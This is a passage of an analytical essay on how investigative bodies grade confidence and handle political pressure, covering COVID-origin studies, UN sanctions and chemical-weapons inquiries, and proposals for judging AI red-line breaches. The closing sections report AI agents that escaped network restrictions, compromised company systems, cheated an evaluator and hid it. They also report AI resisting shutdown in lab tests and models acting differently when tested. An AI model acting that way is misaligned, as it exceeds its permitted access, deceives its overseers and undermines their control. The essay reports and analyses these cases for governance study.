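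If the agencies had had to agree on a single answer in 2021, they could have adopted the most popular one, "a natural origin, with low confidence", which would have hidden the FBI's disagreement. Or they could have said only that both explanations were plausible, which would have been true but told readers little more than Kent's "possible". A single answer would also have made the later changes hard to report. If one agency moves from "undecided" to "low confidence", either the joint answer stays the same and readers don't learn of the change, or it flips and the change looks bigger than it was.

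Separate levels also let the agencies show where they agreed. They all concluded that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon, as the Los Angeles Times' *COVID-19 origins remain a mystery, declassified report shows* (2023) noted. Readers might otherwise assume that agencies divided over the laboratory disagree about everything.

One drawback is that people may count the agencies as votes. Three agencies now favour a laboratory origin, up from one in 2021, but that does not mean there is three times as much evidence. Agencies share much of their intelligence, and the CIA changed its position without any new information. As with the lines of evidence in Brussels, the agencies' agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently. The difference between the FBI's "moderate" and the Department of Energy's "low" may also partly reflect how the two agencies use the words.

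The agencies also gave readers less detail over time. A declassified report in June 2023 named the FBI and the Department of Energy as supporters of the laboratory theory but did not name the four agencies on the other side. It also gave no confidence levels, according to ProPublica, and readers had to get those from the *Wall Street Journal*. When a report lists positions without confidence levels, readers can't tell a tentative guess from a firmer judgement.

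No procedure for combining the agencies' views could have made up for the missing evidence. The agencies said in 2021 that they were unlikely to reach a firm conclusion without new information or more cooperation from China.

### Venezuela and Tren de Aragua, 2025

The pandemic assessments became a political issue, but a dispute in 2025 put more direct pressure on the people who coordinate such findings. That March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. His proclamation said the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. That claim mattered legally because the act applies to an invasion or incursion by a foreign nation or government.

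The intelligence agencies had reached a different conclusion in February. The *New York Times* reported that they did not think Maduro's government was directing the gang, and that their confidence was moderate because they had limited information. The FBI partly disagreed.

After that report, Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, asked the National Intelligence Council to look at the question again. In an email that the *Times* later published, he asked for "some rewriting" and more analysis so the document could not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president.

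The Council's new memorandum, dated 7 April, kept the main conclusion that Maduro's government "probably" had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. It also said that FBI analysts agreed with the overall assessment but thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies.

Asking for a second look was not improper in itself, and someone should have asked for one before the Iraq estimate. Officials may also notice a real gap in a finding that is inconvenient to them, as India did with the Himalayan glaciers. But an objection should be about the evidence, and the reason given in this email was the harm the document could do to Gabbard and Trump. The right to record a dissent may have helped the Council's analysts hold their position, because they could add the FBI's view without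 giving up their own.

In May, shortly after the memorandum became public through a freedom of information request, Gabbard dismissed the Council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics saw the dismissals as punishment for the finding. She also moved the Council from the CIA's headquarters to her own office.

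The dismissals came too late to change the word "probably", but they could still affect later assessments. IPCC authors sometimes soften a sentence because they expect a government to object to it. An analyst who expects to lose a job over a finding has a stronger reason to soften it, and no record of the coordination meeting would show the change.

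## What happens when the accused state helps write the finding?

Foreign governments have no say in what US intelligence agencies write about them. International investigators, by contrast, usually have to deal with the government whose conduct is in question, because it controls the site, the records and many of the witnesses. That government, or an ally, may also belong to the body that receives the report.

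IPCC summaries rarely accuse one government of anything, so they offer little guidance here. Three other cases are more relevant: the joint study by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China of COVID-19's origins, a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the teams that investigated chemical attacks in Syria. China supplied half the members of the joint study team. Russia could delay publication of the North Korea panel's reports but did not write them. Neither the Syrian government nor its ally Russia had any control over the text of the reports on Syria.

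### The joint study in Wuhan

In May 2020, WHO's member states asked it to help identify the virus's "zoonotic" source, meaning the animal it came from. WHO then settled the terms of the study directly with China. The terms did not mention a laboratory accident, and they let China veto team members, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How The WHO’s Hunt For Covid’s Origins Stumbled In China*. WHO said China had not objected to anyone.

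The joint report (WHO, 2021) lists 17 Chinese and 17 international members, who reached all their conclusions together and gave each member's view equal weight. But the members were not equally free to disagree, because many of the Chinese scientists reported to a government that had already ruled out a laboratory accident. International members also told The Wall Street Journal that Chinese foreign ministry officials had attended meetings, while the ministry said none of its officials were in the expert group.

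The team considered four ways the virus could have reached people and graded each on a five-step scale: "extremely unlikely", "unlikely", "possible", "likely" and "very likely".

| Pathway | Grade | Follow-up studies proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From an animal to humans through another animal | Likely to very likely | Yes |
| Directly from an animal to humans | Possible to likely | Yes |
| Through frozen food or its packaging | Possible | Yes |
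| Through a laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely | No |

WHO called this an "arbitrary Likert opinion scale", after the kind of scale used in questionnaires. Its steps had no probabilities attached, and the IPCC's would not have worked. The IPCC uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. The grades for the first two pathways both include "likely", but the pathways are alternatives, so they cannot both be that probable. The scale is therefore better read as a ranking.

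It also had no confidence levels, so the team could not say that a laboratory accident looked unlikely but that it had seen very little evidence, which would have been a fair description of its position. The visit to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses, lasted about three hours. Several members later said they had not seen raw data or the original records on safety, staff and experiments. Under the IPCC's guidance, the team could have used a likelihood term only if it had high confidence.

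The depth of the visit affects how much can be concluded from finding nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with a 20% chance that there was an accident, or odds of 1 to 4. If a short visit would miss the signs of a real accident 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the odds to 0.8 to 4, or about 17%. If a full audit would miss them only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the odds to 0.1 to 4, or about 2%. It would be reasonable to call an accident "extremely unlikely" after the full audit but not after the short visit.

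The team had other reasons for its grade. The laboratories had no record of a closely related virus from before December 2019, and they said antibody tests on their staff were negative. Most of this evidence came from the institutions under suspicion. It may be true, but the team could not check it.

The grade for frozen food is harder to explain. The report described the probability of contamination from an animal reservoir as "very low" and said this route would have been "extraordinary" in 2019, when the virus was not yet widespread. It still graded the route "possible", two steps above its grade for the laboratory route. There was some evidence for frozen food, including live virus found on the packaging of frozen imports in Qingdao in 2020, but by then infected people worldwide could have contaminated the packages. Chinese officials favoured the frozen-food explanation, and many independent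 researchers thought it unlikely. The team therefore seems to have applied different standards to the two routes, although this alone doesn't show that anyone bargained over the grades.

### What did the team leader say was negotiated?

On 8 February 2021 the team voted unanimously for "extremely unlikely" by a show of hands, with the Chinese members on one side of the room and the international members on the other. Peter Daszak, whose organisation had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, said that because of this connection he waited until everyone else had given an opinion.

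When the report came out in March, Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO food safety expert who led the international side, said the members had reached consensus by "arguing, by convincing each other" (transcript of WHO's *Press briefing by the international team*, 2021). He said there had been political pressure "from all sides", including from outside China, but nobody had pressed them to remove a critical element. If they had failed to agree, he said, they would have printed the different views, though he thought that would have made the report less helpful. He also said they had not audited any laboratory.

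In a documentary broadcast by the Danish channel TV2 in August 2021, Ben Embarek said that the Chinese team had resisted including the laboratory theory in the report, according to the South China Morning Post. Shortly before the mission ended, the two sides agreed that the report would mention the theory but would not recommend specific studies of it.

So by his account, the team negotiated both whether the hypothesis appeared and whether to propose following it up. He was less clear about the grade. Asked whether China had required the words "extremely unlikely", he replied that it was "the category we chose to put it in at the end, yes", according to a Washington Post account quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The "yes" might have been agreement with the interviewer, but "we chose" suggests that the team decided for itself. He added that "extremely unlikely" did not mean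 impossible.

Ben Embarek's quoted words do not establish that China bargained for the grade, but some later accounts included it in the compromise. ScandAsia's *Following interview with Danish researcher* did so, as did *WHO leader and Wuhan Institute of Virology collaborator clashed in ‘ugly’ meeting* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has published many documents on the laboratory theory. The U.S. Right to Know article also noted that Ben Embarek had since distanced himself from his comments and blamed a mistranslation.

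The agreement on follow-up studies may still have affected the wording. If the team had called a laboratory accident "possible", readers would have asked why it proposed follow-up studies for frozen food but not for a laboratory accident. Ben Embarek gave reporters a scientific reason for leaving those studies out, saying the team had stronger leads elsewhere. Both that reason and the agreement could have played a part.

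How the joint report defined its categories also mattered. In the documentary, Ben Embarek described a bat infecting a researcher who was collecting samples in the wild as a "probable hypothesis". The report defined a laboratory incident as an accidental infection of staff "from laboratory activities". An infection in the field could count as either a laboratory incident or direct transmission from an animal, so the same event might be graded "extremely unlikely" or "possible to likely". Negotiators who can't change a grade may therefore still be able to influence which events it covers.

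### China's response and the 2025 report

China welcomed the joint report. The Chinese team's leader, Liang Wannian, had gone further than the agreed grade and said a laboratory origin was impossible because no such virus was being stored in China. In August 2021, China's ambassador to Denmark called the report's conclusions scientific and objective and any attempt to overturn them "political manipulation" (The Copenhagen Post, *Chinese ambassador in Denmark*, 2021). China's foreign ministry said the Danish media had distorted Ben Embarek's remarks. According to ScandAsia, a deputy foreign minister said China had never opposed the laboratory theory, only its politicisation.

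The ambassador could cite "extremely unlikely" as the view of international experts as well as Chinese ones. A statement by China alone would have carried less weight, so China had reason to defend the wording long after the mission ended.

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not accept the grade. Two days after the team announced it, he told member states that all hypotheses remained open. When the report came out, he revived the laboratory theory (Hong Kong Free Press, *Covid-19 China deflects questions after WHO chief revives lab leak theory*, 2021). The United States and 13 other countries complained that the team had lacked access to complete, original data.

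WHO then set up a standing group of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). The group could report without China's approval, and it published WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* on 27 June 2025. Its chair, Marietjie Venter, said most of the scientific data supported an animal origin, as the joint study had concluded. But according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025), the group could not evaluate the laboratory hypothesis because China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences and detailed biosecurity information, despite repeated requests.

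The two reports therefore agreed on which explanation had the most support but disagreed on what to say about the laboratory. The joint study gave the laboratory hypothesis its lowest grade because evidence was lacking, while SAGO declined to rule it out for the same reason. SAGO's approach seems better, since neither group had the records it needed. But SAGO also had four more years of research and public criticism of the first report to draw on, so the difference in procedure may not fully explain the difference in findings.

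Removing China's approval did not produce agreement either. One member of SAGO resigned in the week of publication and three asked for their names to be taken off the report, according to Global News. Tedros said some disagreement was to be expected. The other 23 members later summarised their conclusions in Nature's *COVID’s origins*. The group had also split earlier, and its preliminary report in June 2022 noted that members from Brazil, China and Russia opposed further study of the laboratory hypothesis because they saw no new evidence against the joint study's conclusion. Readers of that report could see who disagreed and why, whereas a name missing from a list of authors does not explain the disagreement.

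### The North Korea sanctions panel

The UN Security Council created a Panel of Experts in 2009 to report on violations of its sanctions on North Korea. The panel eventually had eight experts, including nationals of the Council's five permanent members. They were supposed to be independent, and governments did not approve the wording of their reports. But the panel first gave each report to a sanctions committee made up of all the Council's members, any of which could object to publication.

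In early August 2018, the panel submitted a midterm report that described violations by some Russian actors. It also cited "a massive increase" in illicit ship-to-ship transfers of petroleum products, according to Lederer's *US accuses Russia of altering North Korea sanctions report* (2018). Russia held up the report. One diplomat said Russia objected to a finding that North Korea had exceeded its cap on oil imports, according to DW's *Russia stops release of UN North Korea report*. Russia also complained about leaks of the committee's information to the press.

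The panel then took some of Russia's amendments into account, and Russia said the changes had improved the report. But the United States used the same power to object, and the report did not go beyond the Council (Security Council Report, *DPRK/Non-proliferation Briefing*, 2018). Nikki Haley, the US ambassador, accused the panel of "caving to Russian pressure" and called for the release of the original.

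Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, did not deny asking for changes. He said that the panel's work had become politicised and had ignored Russia's viewpoint, and "therefore we insisted on having our position reflected in the document" (Euronews, 2018). This request would be fair if Russia only wanted its reply printed beside the accusation, because a government should be able to answer a charge and may know something the investigators missed. It would be different if the panel removed or weakened a charge that the evidence supported. Haley said this had happened, but outsiders could not compare the two versions because neither was published.

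The United States also had an interest in the text. Besheer (2018) reported in *US* that it had given the panel evidence of Russian violations, so it was defending its own case as well as the panel's independence. The UK's ambassador, Karen Pierce, made a more general objection, stressing that the report was independent, which raised the question of whether any delegation should object to its findings.

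Because states could stop publication, they could influence the wording without a formal right to edit it. An expert who expects a government to block a report may accept a weaker sentence to get the rest published. In this case, the concession did not get the report published. China had used the same power over the panel's 2010–2011 report, which was not made public because of Chinese concerns.

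The delay did not permanently suppress every finding. The panel's next report, published in March 2019, also described a massive increase in illegal petroleum transfers.

Five years later, on 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia said that Western states had refused to consider time limits on the sanctions. Critics pointed out that the panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team. The team can publish without Russia's permission, but it can't claim to speak for the UN, and Russia can dismiss it as a group of opponents.

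### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. It sent a fact-finding mission to Syria in 2014, but the mission could only determine whether someone had used chemicals as weapons, not who had done so. In August 2015, the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia, then Syria's main ally, voted for it.

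A panel of three led the mechanism and decided on its conclusions. It reported to the Security Council, but no state had to approve the text. The panel named a culprit only when it judged the evidence "overwhelming", "substantial" or, at the lowest level, "sufficient". By October 2016 it had examined nine attacks. It attributed three to Syrian government forces and one to Islamic State, and named no culprit for the other five.

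These terms graded the evidence, as confidence levels do, and had no probabilities attached. Unlike "medium confidence" in an IPCC report, "sufficient" also marked the point at which the panel would accuse someone.

The most disputed finding concerned a sarin attack that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. In October the panel said it was "confident" that Syria's government was responsible, although "confident" was not a term on the panel's own scale. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town or taken samples at Shayrat, the airbase from which the attacking aircraft was said to have flown. It also questioned who had handled the samples the panel used and whether opposition sources were reliable.

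Some of these were real weaknesses. The investigators didn't visit the town because they considered it too dangerous, but evidence collected there would still have been useful. The panel itself disclosed that hospital records showed dozens of patients admitted before the attack. It said this could mean staging or poor record-keeping amid the chaos, and that it didn't change the conclusion. But samples that the Syrian government had supplied from the site also contained sarin, and chemical traces in them matched the government's production method. Those results are hard to explain by saying that only the opposition had handled the evidence.

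Although Russia could not edit the finding, it could end the mechanism by vetoing its extension. It vetoed one extension on 24 October 2017, two days before the report, arguing that the Council should read the report first. It vetoed two more proposals on 16 and 17 November, the second for an extension of only 30 days. A rival draft that Russia supported would have required a new investigation of Khan Shaykhun, but it got only four votes, and the mechanism then closed.

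Its successor did not depend on the Security Council. In June 2018, OPCW member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Russia argued that this went beyond the treaty and took over a power of the Council. But no state has a veto in the OPCW, which can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Opponents then tried to block the budget for the work and lost 99 to 27.

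The new Investigation and Identification Team names a party when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the party was responsible. International commissions of inquiry often use this standard, which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks near Ltamenah in March 2017. It has also attributed an attack to Islamic State.

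If a report uses a single threshold, a finding either meets it or does not appear, so governments have no grade to negotiate. But readers can't tell a finding that barely met the threshold from one that was almost certain. The mechanism's three grades were more informative, at least when it used them.

States still vote on what to do about a finding. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote in the OPCW, by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. They did not vote on whether the finding was true, so a government that opposed the penalty could not ask for weaker wording in the finding in exchange for its support.

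Syria refused to cooperate with the team, and the dispute shifted to the investigators' credibility. After a 2019 report on an attack in Douma, leaked internal documents showed that OPCW staff had questioned whether aircraft dropped the chlorine cylinders found there. Russia promoted their criticisms at the Security Council. The OPCW said that one disputed engineering assessment had addressed who was responsible, which was outside the fact-finding mission's mandate. An inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. In 2023 the identification team examined and rejected the theory that the attack was staged, and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

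The OPCW may have judged the evidence correctly and still handled the disagreement badly. Readers first learned of the dissent from leaks rather than from the report, which made the organisation look as though it had something to hide.

### Where the pressure falls

| Investigation | States' control over the report | Main targets of pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WHO–China study | Chinese experts shared the drafting and had to agree | Inclusion of a hypothesis, recommendations, access to data |
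| WHO's advisory group | No state approval | Access to data |
| North Korea panel | Any state on the committee could object to publication | Wording in 2018, mandate in 2024 |
| UN–OPCW mechanism in Syria | No state approval, but the mandate needed renewal | Mandate and methods |
| OPCW identification team | No state approval, no veto over the mandate | Access, budget and credibility |

States tried to influence the wording when they could, and otherwise attacked the investigators' authority, evidence or reputation. This is what one would expect if governments use whatever means they have to avoid blame. But five investigations of three subjects are too few to establish a rule, and several details don't fit the pattern neatly.

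China helped draft the finding and still restricted access to the data. It presented mostly its own analyses in Wuhan and refused to hand over the raw records of 76,000 patients. Shared drafting seems to have added pressure on the wording without easing the restrictions on access.

Pressure also came from outside the accused side. Daszak wrote in an email that, during a video call a few days after the team left Wuhan, Tedros had "openly tried to get us to change" the laboratory grade to something more likely. WHO denied asking for a change and said Tedros had only explained why the grade was unsubstantiated, according to U.S. Right to Know. If Daszak was right, the head of WHO pressed unsuccessfully for what was probably the better-supported position. In 2018 the United States, which wanted the stronger version of the North Korea report, kept the amended version from the public.

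In November 2016 Russia voted to renew the mechanism, weeks after the mechanism had blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks, so an unwelcome finding was not always enough to provoke a veto. The stakes were higher a year later, after the United States had launched missiles at Shayrat in response to the sarin attack, but it is hard to know how much this influenced Russia's decision to veto renewal.

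A government can also affect a confidence level without negotiating over it. If it withholds records, honest investigators may have to report lower confidence or no conclusion, as SAGO did about the laboratory hypothesis. The finding is then weaker than full access might have produced, even though its confidence level accurately describes the evidence investigators had.

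## Who would approve a finding that an AI red line was crossed?

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement gives any body the power to declare that a state or a company crossed an AI red line, and governments have not agreed on what the red lines are. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It bans some uses of AI and lets regulators fine companies that violate the bans, but it applies only to the EU market and exempts military uses.

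International groups of experts publish assessments of AI, including one about a serious incident at a named company. Governments don't approve the wording of these assessments, so delegations can't weaken or delete a confidence term as they did in Brussels. But the experts have no mandate to decide whether a red line was crossed.

### Talks on red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, called on governments to agree on AI red lines by the end of 2026. That deadline now looks out of reach because the main proposals under discussion are for agreements in 2027.

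Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency next year. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the core principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, along with four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
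- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are aims more than prohibitions, and the announcement does not say who would decide that someone had failed to meet them. The third guardrail comes closest, but it is about developers, not states. More detail may come soon. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

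The institute's letter, on which Burnham based his warning, shows how such bodies currently express doubt. "We believe, though remain highly uncertain," the institute wrote, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute was open about its low confidence, but readers can't tell from "could" whether it meant a 10% or a 70% chance.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation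 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. A breach finding would need both the baselines, to define the line, and the methods, to show that someone crossed it. Guterres also repeated his call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

Countries are divided even over the UN's role in hosting such discussions. A UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming that role for non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. The draft would not have let the UN judge anyone's conduct, yet fewer than half of the 183 countries that voted or abstained supported it.

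### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly had agreed more easily in August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts who assess the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. United Nations University (2025) noted that people often compare the panel to the IPCC. The two bodies do similar work, but governments have much less control over the panel's text than over the IPCC's.

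Anyone could apply to join the panel, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. The secretary-general's office had to weigh expertise, discipline, gender and geography, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They chose Bengio and Ressa as their first co-chairs.

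The panel presents an annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all UN members, and can also issue thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN staff who support the panel do not direct its scientific work, and its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Governments therefore help choose who writes the reports but have no say in their content.

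The panel is unlikely to issue breach findings under its current mandate. It does not set rules or enforce standards, and it covers only non-military AI. For example, if states agreed never to let AI control the launch of nuclear weapons, a suspected violation would fall outside the panel's mandate.

### What states wanted

Some governments wanted more influence over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel on administration and governance, as well as more involvement in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

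By Oweke's account, even the developing countries sought much less than line-by-line approval. Both sides had a reasonable case, since governments may ignore findings they had no part in shaping but can also damage a panel's credibility by getting too involved. This account comes from a single negotiator, who represented one of the two sides.

The blocs agreed more readily that technology companies should not influence the panel. That influence may be hard to prevent, because four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. Governments also wanted to limit the UN's role, partly because UN agencies compete for AI work and funding.

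A plenary of governments decides the IPCC's rules of procedure, including how reports are approved. Resolution 79/325 includes no process for giving the panel such rules. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". The panel is therefore free of government approval partly by deliberate choice and partly because the negotiators could not agree on more. A later resolution could reopen the question of government approval.

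### How the panel graded its first findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, whereas an IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. The panel (2026) warned in the report that AI capabilities were improving faster than methods for managing the risks.

The panel used words such as "may" and "likely", but neither its introduction nor its executive summary defines a scale for them. It uses "may" to express confidence in a past measurement, writing that AI "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" for researchers screening papers. It also uses "may" to express the likelihood of a future event, writing that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

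Some passages are informative without a confidence scale. The panel cites US data showing a roughly 15% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect. A reader learns more from these two results than from a statement that AI "may" reduce employment. The panel takes the difference as evidence that institutions matter, which is plausible, though differences in the studies' methods could also explain it.

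The panel also often explains where its evidence comes from. For instance, it writes that "in laboratory settings" AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Readers learn from this that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

The panel is less open about disagreement than US intelligence agencies are. Its report carries a disclaimer that it represents a "broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This lets members leave some disputes unsettled, but the disclaimer doesn't identify who disagreed or about what, so readers can't distinguish a sentence that all 40 members supported from one that several disliked.

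The report also identifies obstacles to proving a breach. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Companies also set their own models' risk thresholds, and nobody outside checks them against a common standard. So a panel that needed no government's approval might still depend on the accused company for its evidence, much as WHO's advisory group depended on China.

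Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticized the report's treatment of responsibility by comparing its definition of AI with earlier ones from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", while the panel described systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning who builds them. Salvaggio acknowledged that another passage in the report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. A finding that a red line was crossed has to name a party, but a report can describe what an AI system did without settling who was responsible.

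### The brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

The panel's next publication was closer to a breach finding because it examined a particular event. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on their network access and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

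The panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" and promised to keep earlier versions available when it posts new ones. Readers will therefore be able to see if the panel later weakens a claim, which they often can't do with an IPCC summary. The brief is the panel's most accusatory document so far, but Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

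The panel did not need to grade its confidence that the intrusion had happened, since both companies had disclosed it. Its harder task was to say what the incident implied. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what the incident shows from what could happen with more capable systems:

| Presented as shown by the incident | Presented as possible or unknown |
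| --- | --- |
| Agents had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it | The same mechanisms could lead to more serious risks in more capable agents |
| Basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked | Whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them |
| People stopped this activity | Whether people will keep control of more capable agents |

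The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It noted that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others think them highly unlikely, and it concluded that no reliable estimate exists. It also stated that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable. IPCC authors similarly leave out a confidence grade when evidence is limited and agreement is low.

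The press release was less careful elsewhere, stating without qualification that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident can show that safeguards failed, but a claim about the whole model needs more evidence, and readers can't tell from the sentence how sure the panel was. The wording then changed in the UN's own news story, which appears as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) and opens by saying that "current firewalls" are unravelling.

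Even if states had agreed on a red line, they could have accepted every fact about the incident with high confidence and still disagreed about whether it crossed the line. By the panel's definition, people have lost control of an AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. OpenAI's agents escaped their constraints for a time, but people did stop them. A state could say that the incident met this definition by emphasising "reliably", or that it did not by emphasising "stop". The first guardrail in the British proposal has the same problem, because the agents did not do what people wanted but people did step in.

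### Responses to the brief

World leaders were gathering in New York when the brief came out, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days later. In November, Guterres told the Council that governments must use the panel and the Global Dialogue "to build effective cooperation". Burnham, by contrast, relied on advice from Britain's own institute. Governments with their own experts can check the panel's judgements against a second opinion, but they can also choose whichever opinion suits them.

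The panel's account of the facts relied partly on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish. METR's investigation provided an independent check.

Some academics thought the panel had been too lenient with OpenAI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the agents had done what one would expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. In their view, this was a failure of corporate oversight, and the panel should have said more about legal liability. They also criticised the panel as opaque and objected to its description of agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group, because this attributes motives to software.

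Tucker and colleagues have a point about the language. A note in the brief says that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but "willingly" is hard to read that way. A breach finding that used such words could make a company's decision look like the machine's. But the same note says that the agents' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment, and the press release gave overlooked cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the brief discusses liability, though they think it puts too much weight on technical fixes.

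### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older project, the International AI Safety Report, which began after governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Governments have a more direct role in this project than in the UN panel. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN have representatives on its Expert Advisory Panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, which describes the procedures for the first edition, says these representatives advise the chair on the report's development.

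Governments' nominees can comment on the report, but they do not approve its text. The independent experts who write it have the final say on its content, as they did for the 2026 edition. If a disagreement persists, the procedures allow the report to note dissenting views. A nominee who thinks a claim is too strong can therefore try to persuade the writers or ask them to record the objection, but can't block a sentence by refusing to agree.

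Companies can also comment. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with civil society groups. These reviewers know the technology well, and some work for firms that a future breach finding might name.

The 2026 edition expresses uncertainty mainly in ordinary words and by describing gaps in the evidence, rather than with a numerical scale like the IPCC's. For example, it reports that several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is a sensible reason for caution, but "could not rule out" is as consistent with a 2% chance as with a 60% one. This wording would not establish that a company had crossed a red line prohibiting models that give such help, though it might be enough if the red line required companies to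 rule out the danger before release.

| | IPCC summary | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve it line by line | None | Nominees advise the chair |
| Uncertainty terms | Defined scales | Mostly ordinary words | Mostly ordinary words |
| Disagreement among those involved | A footnote or a statement in the meeting report | A general disclaimer | Dissenting views can be noted |

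### Proposals for a body that could decide

Some researchers have proposed stronger institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies. Its co-authors included Bengio and people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One body, a Commission on Frontier AI, would build expert consensus, much as the UN panel now tries to do. Another, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards and might also monitor compliance, either independently or with industry groups. Monitoring could include audits, evaluations and licences.

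Of the proposals discussed here, this one goes furthest towards a body that could find a breach. Guterres's framework would have "credible and independent oversight", and the Manchester Compact would have independent experts check on developers, but neither proposal yet specifies who would make the final decision, by what vote or to what standard of proof. Ho and colleagues focused mainly on what such institutions could do and left many design details for later.

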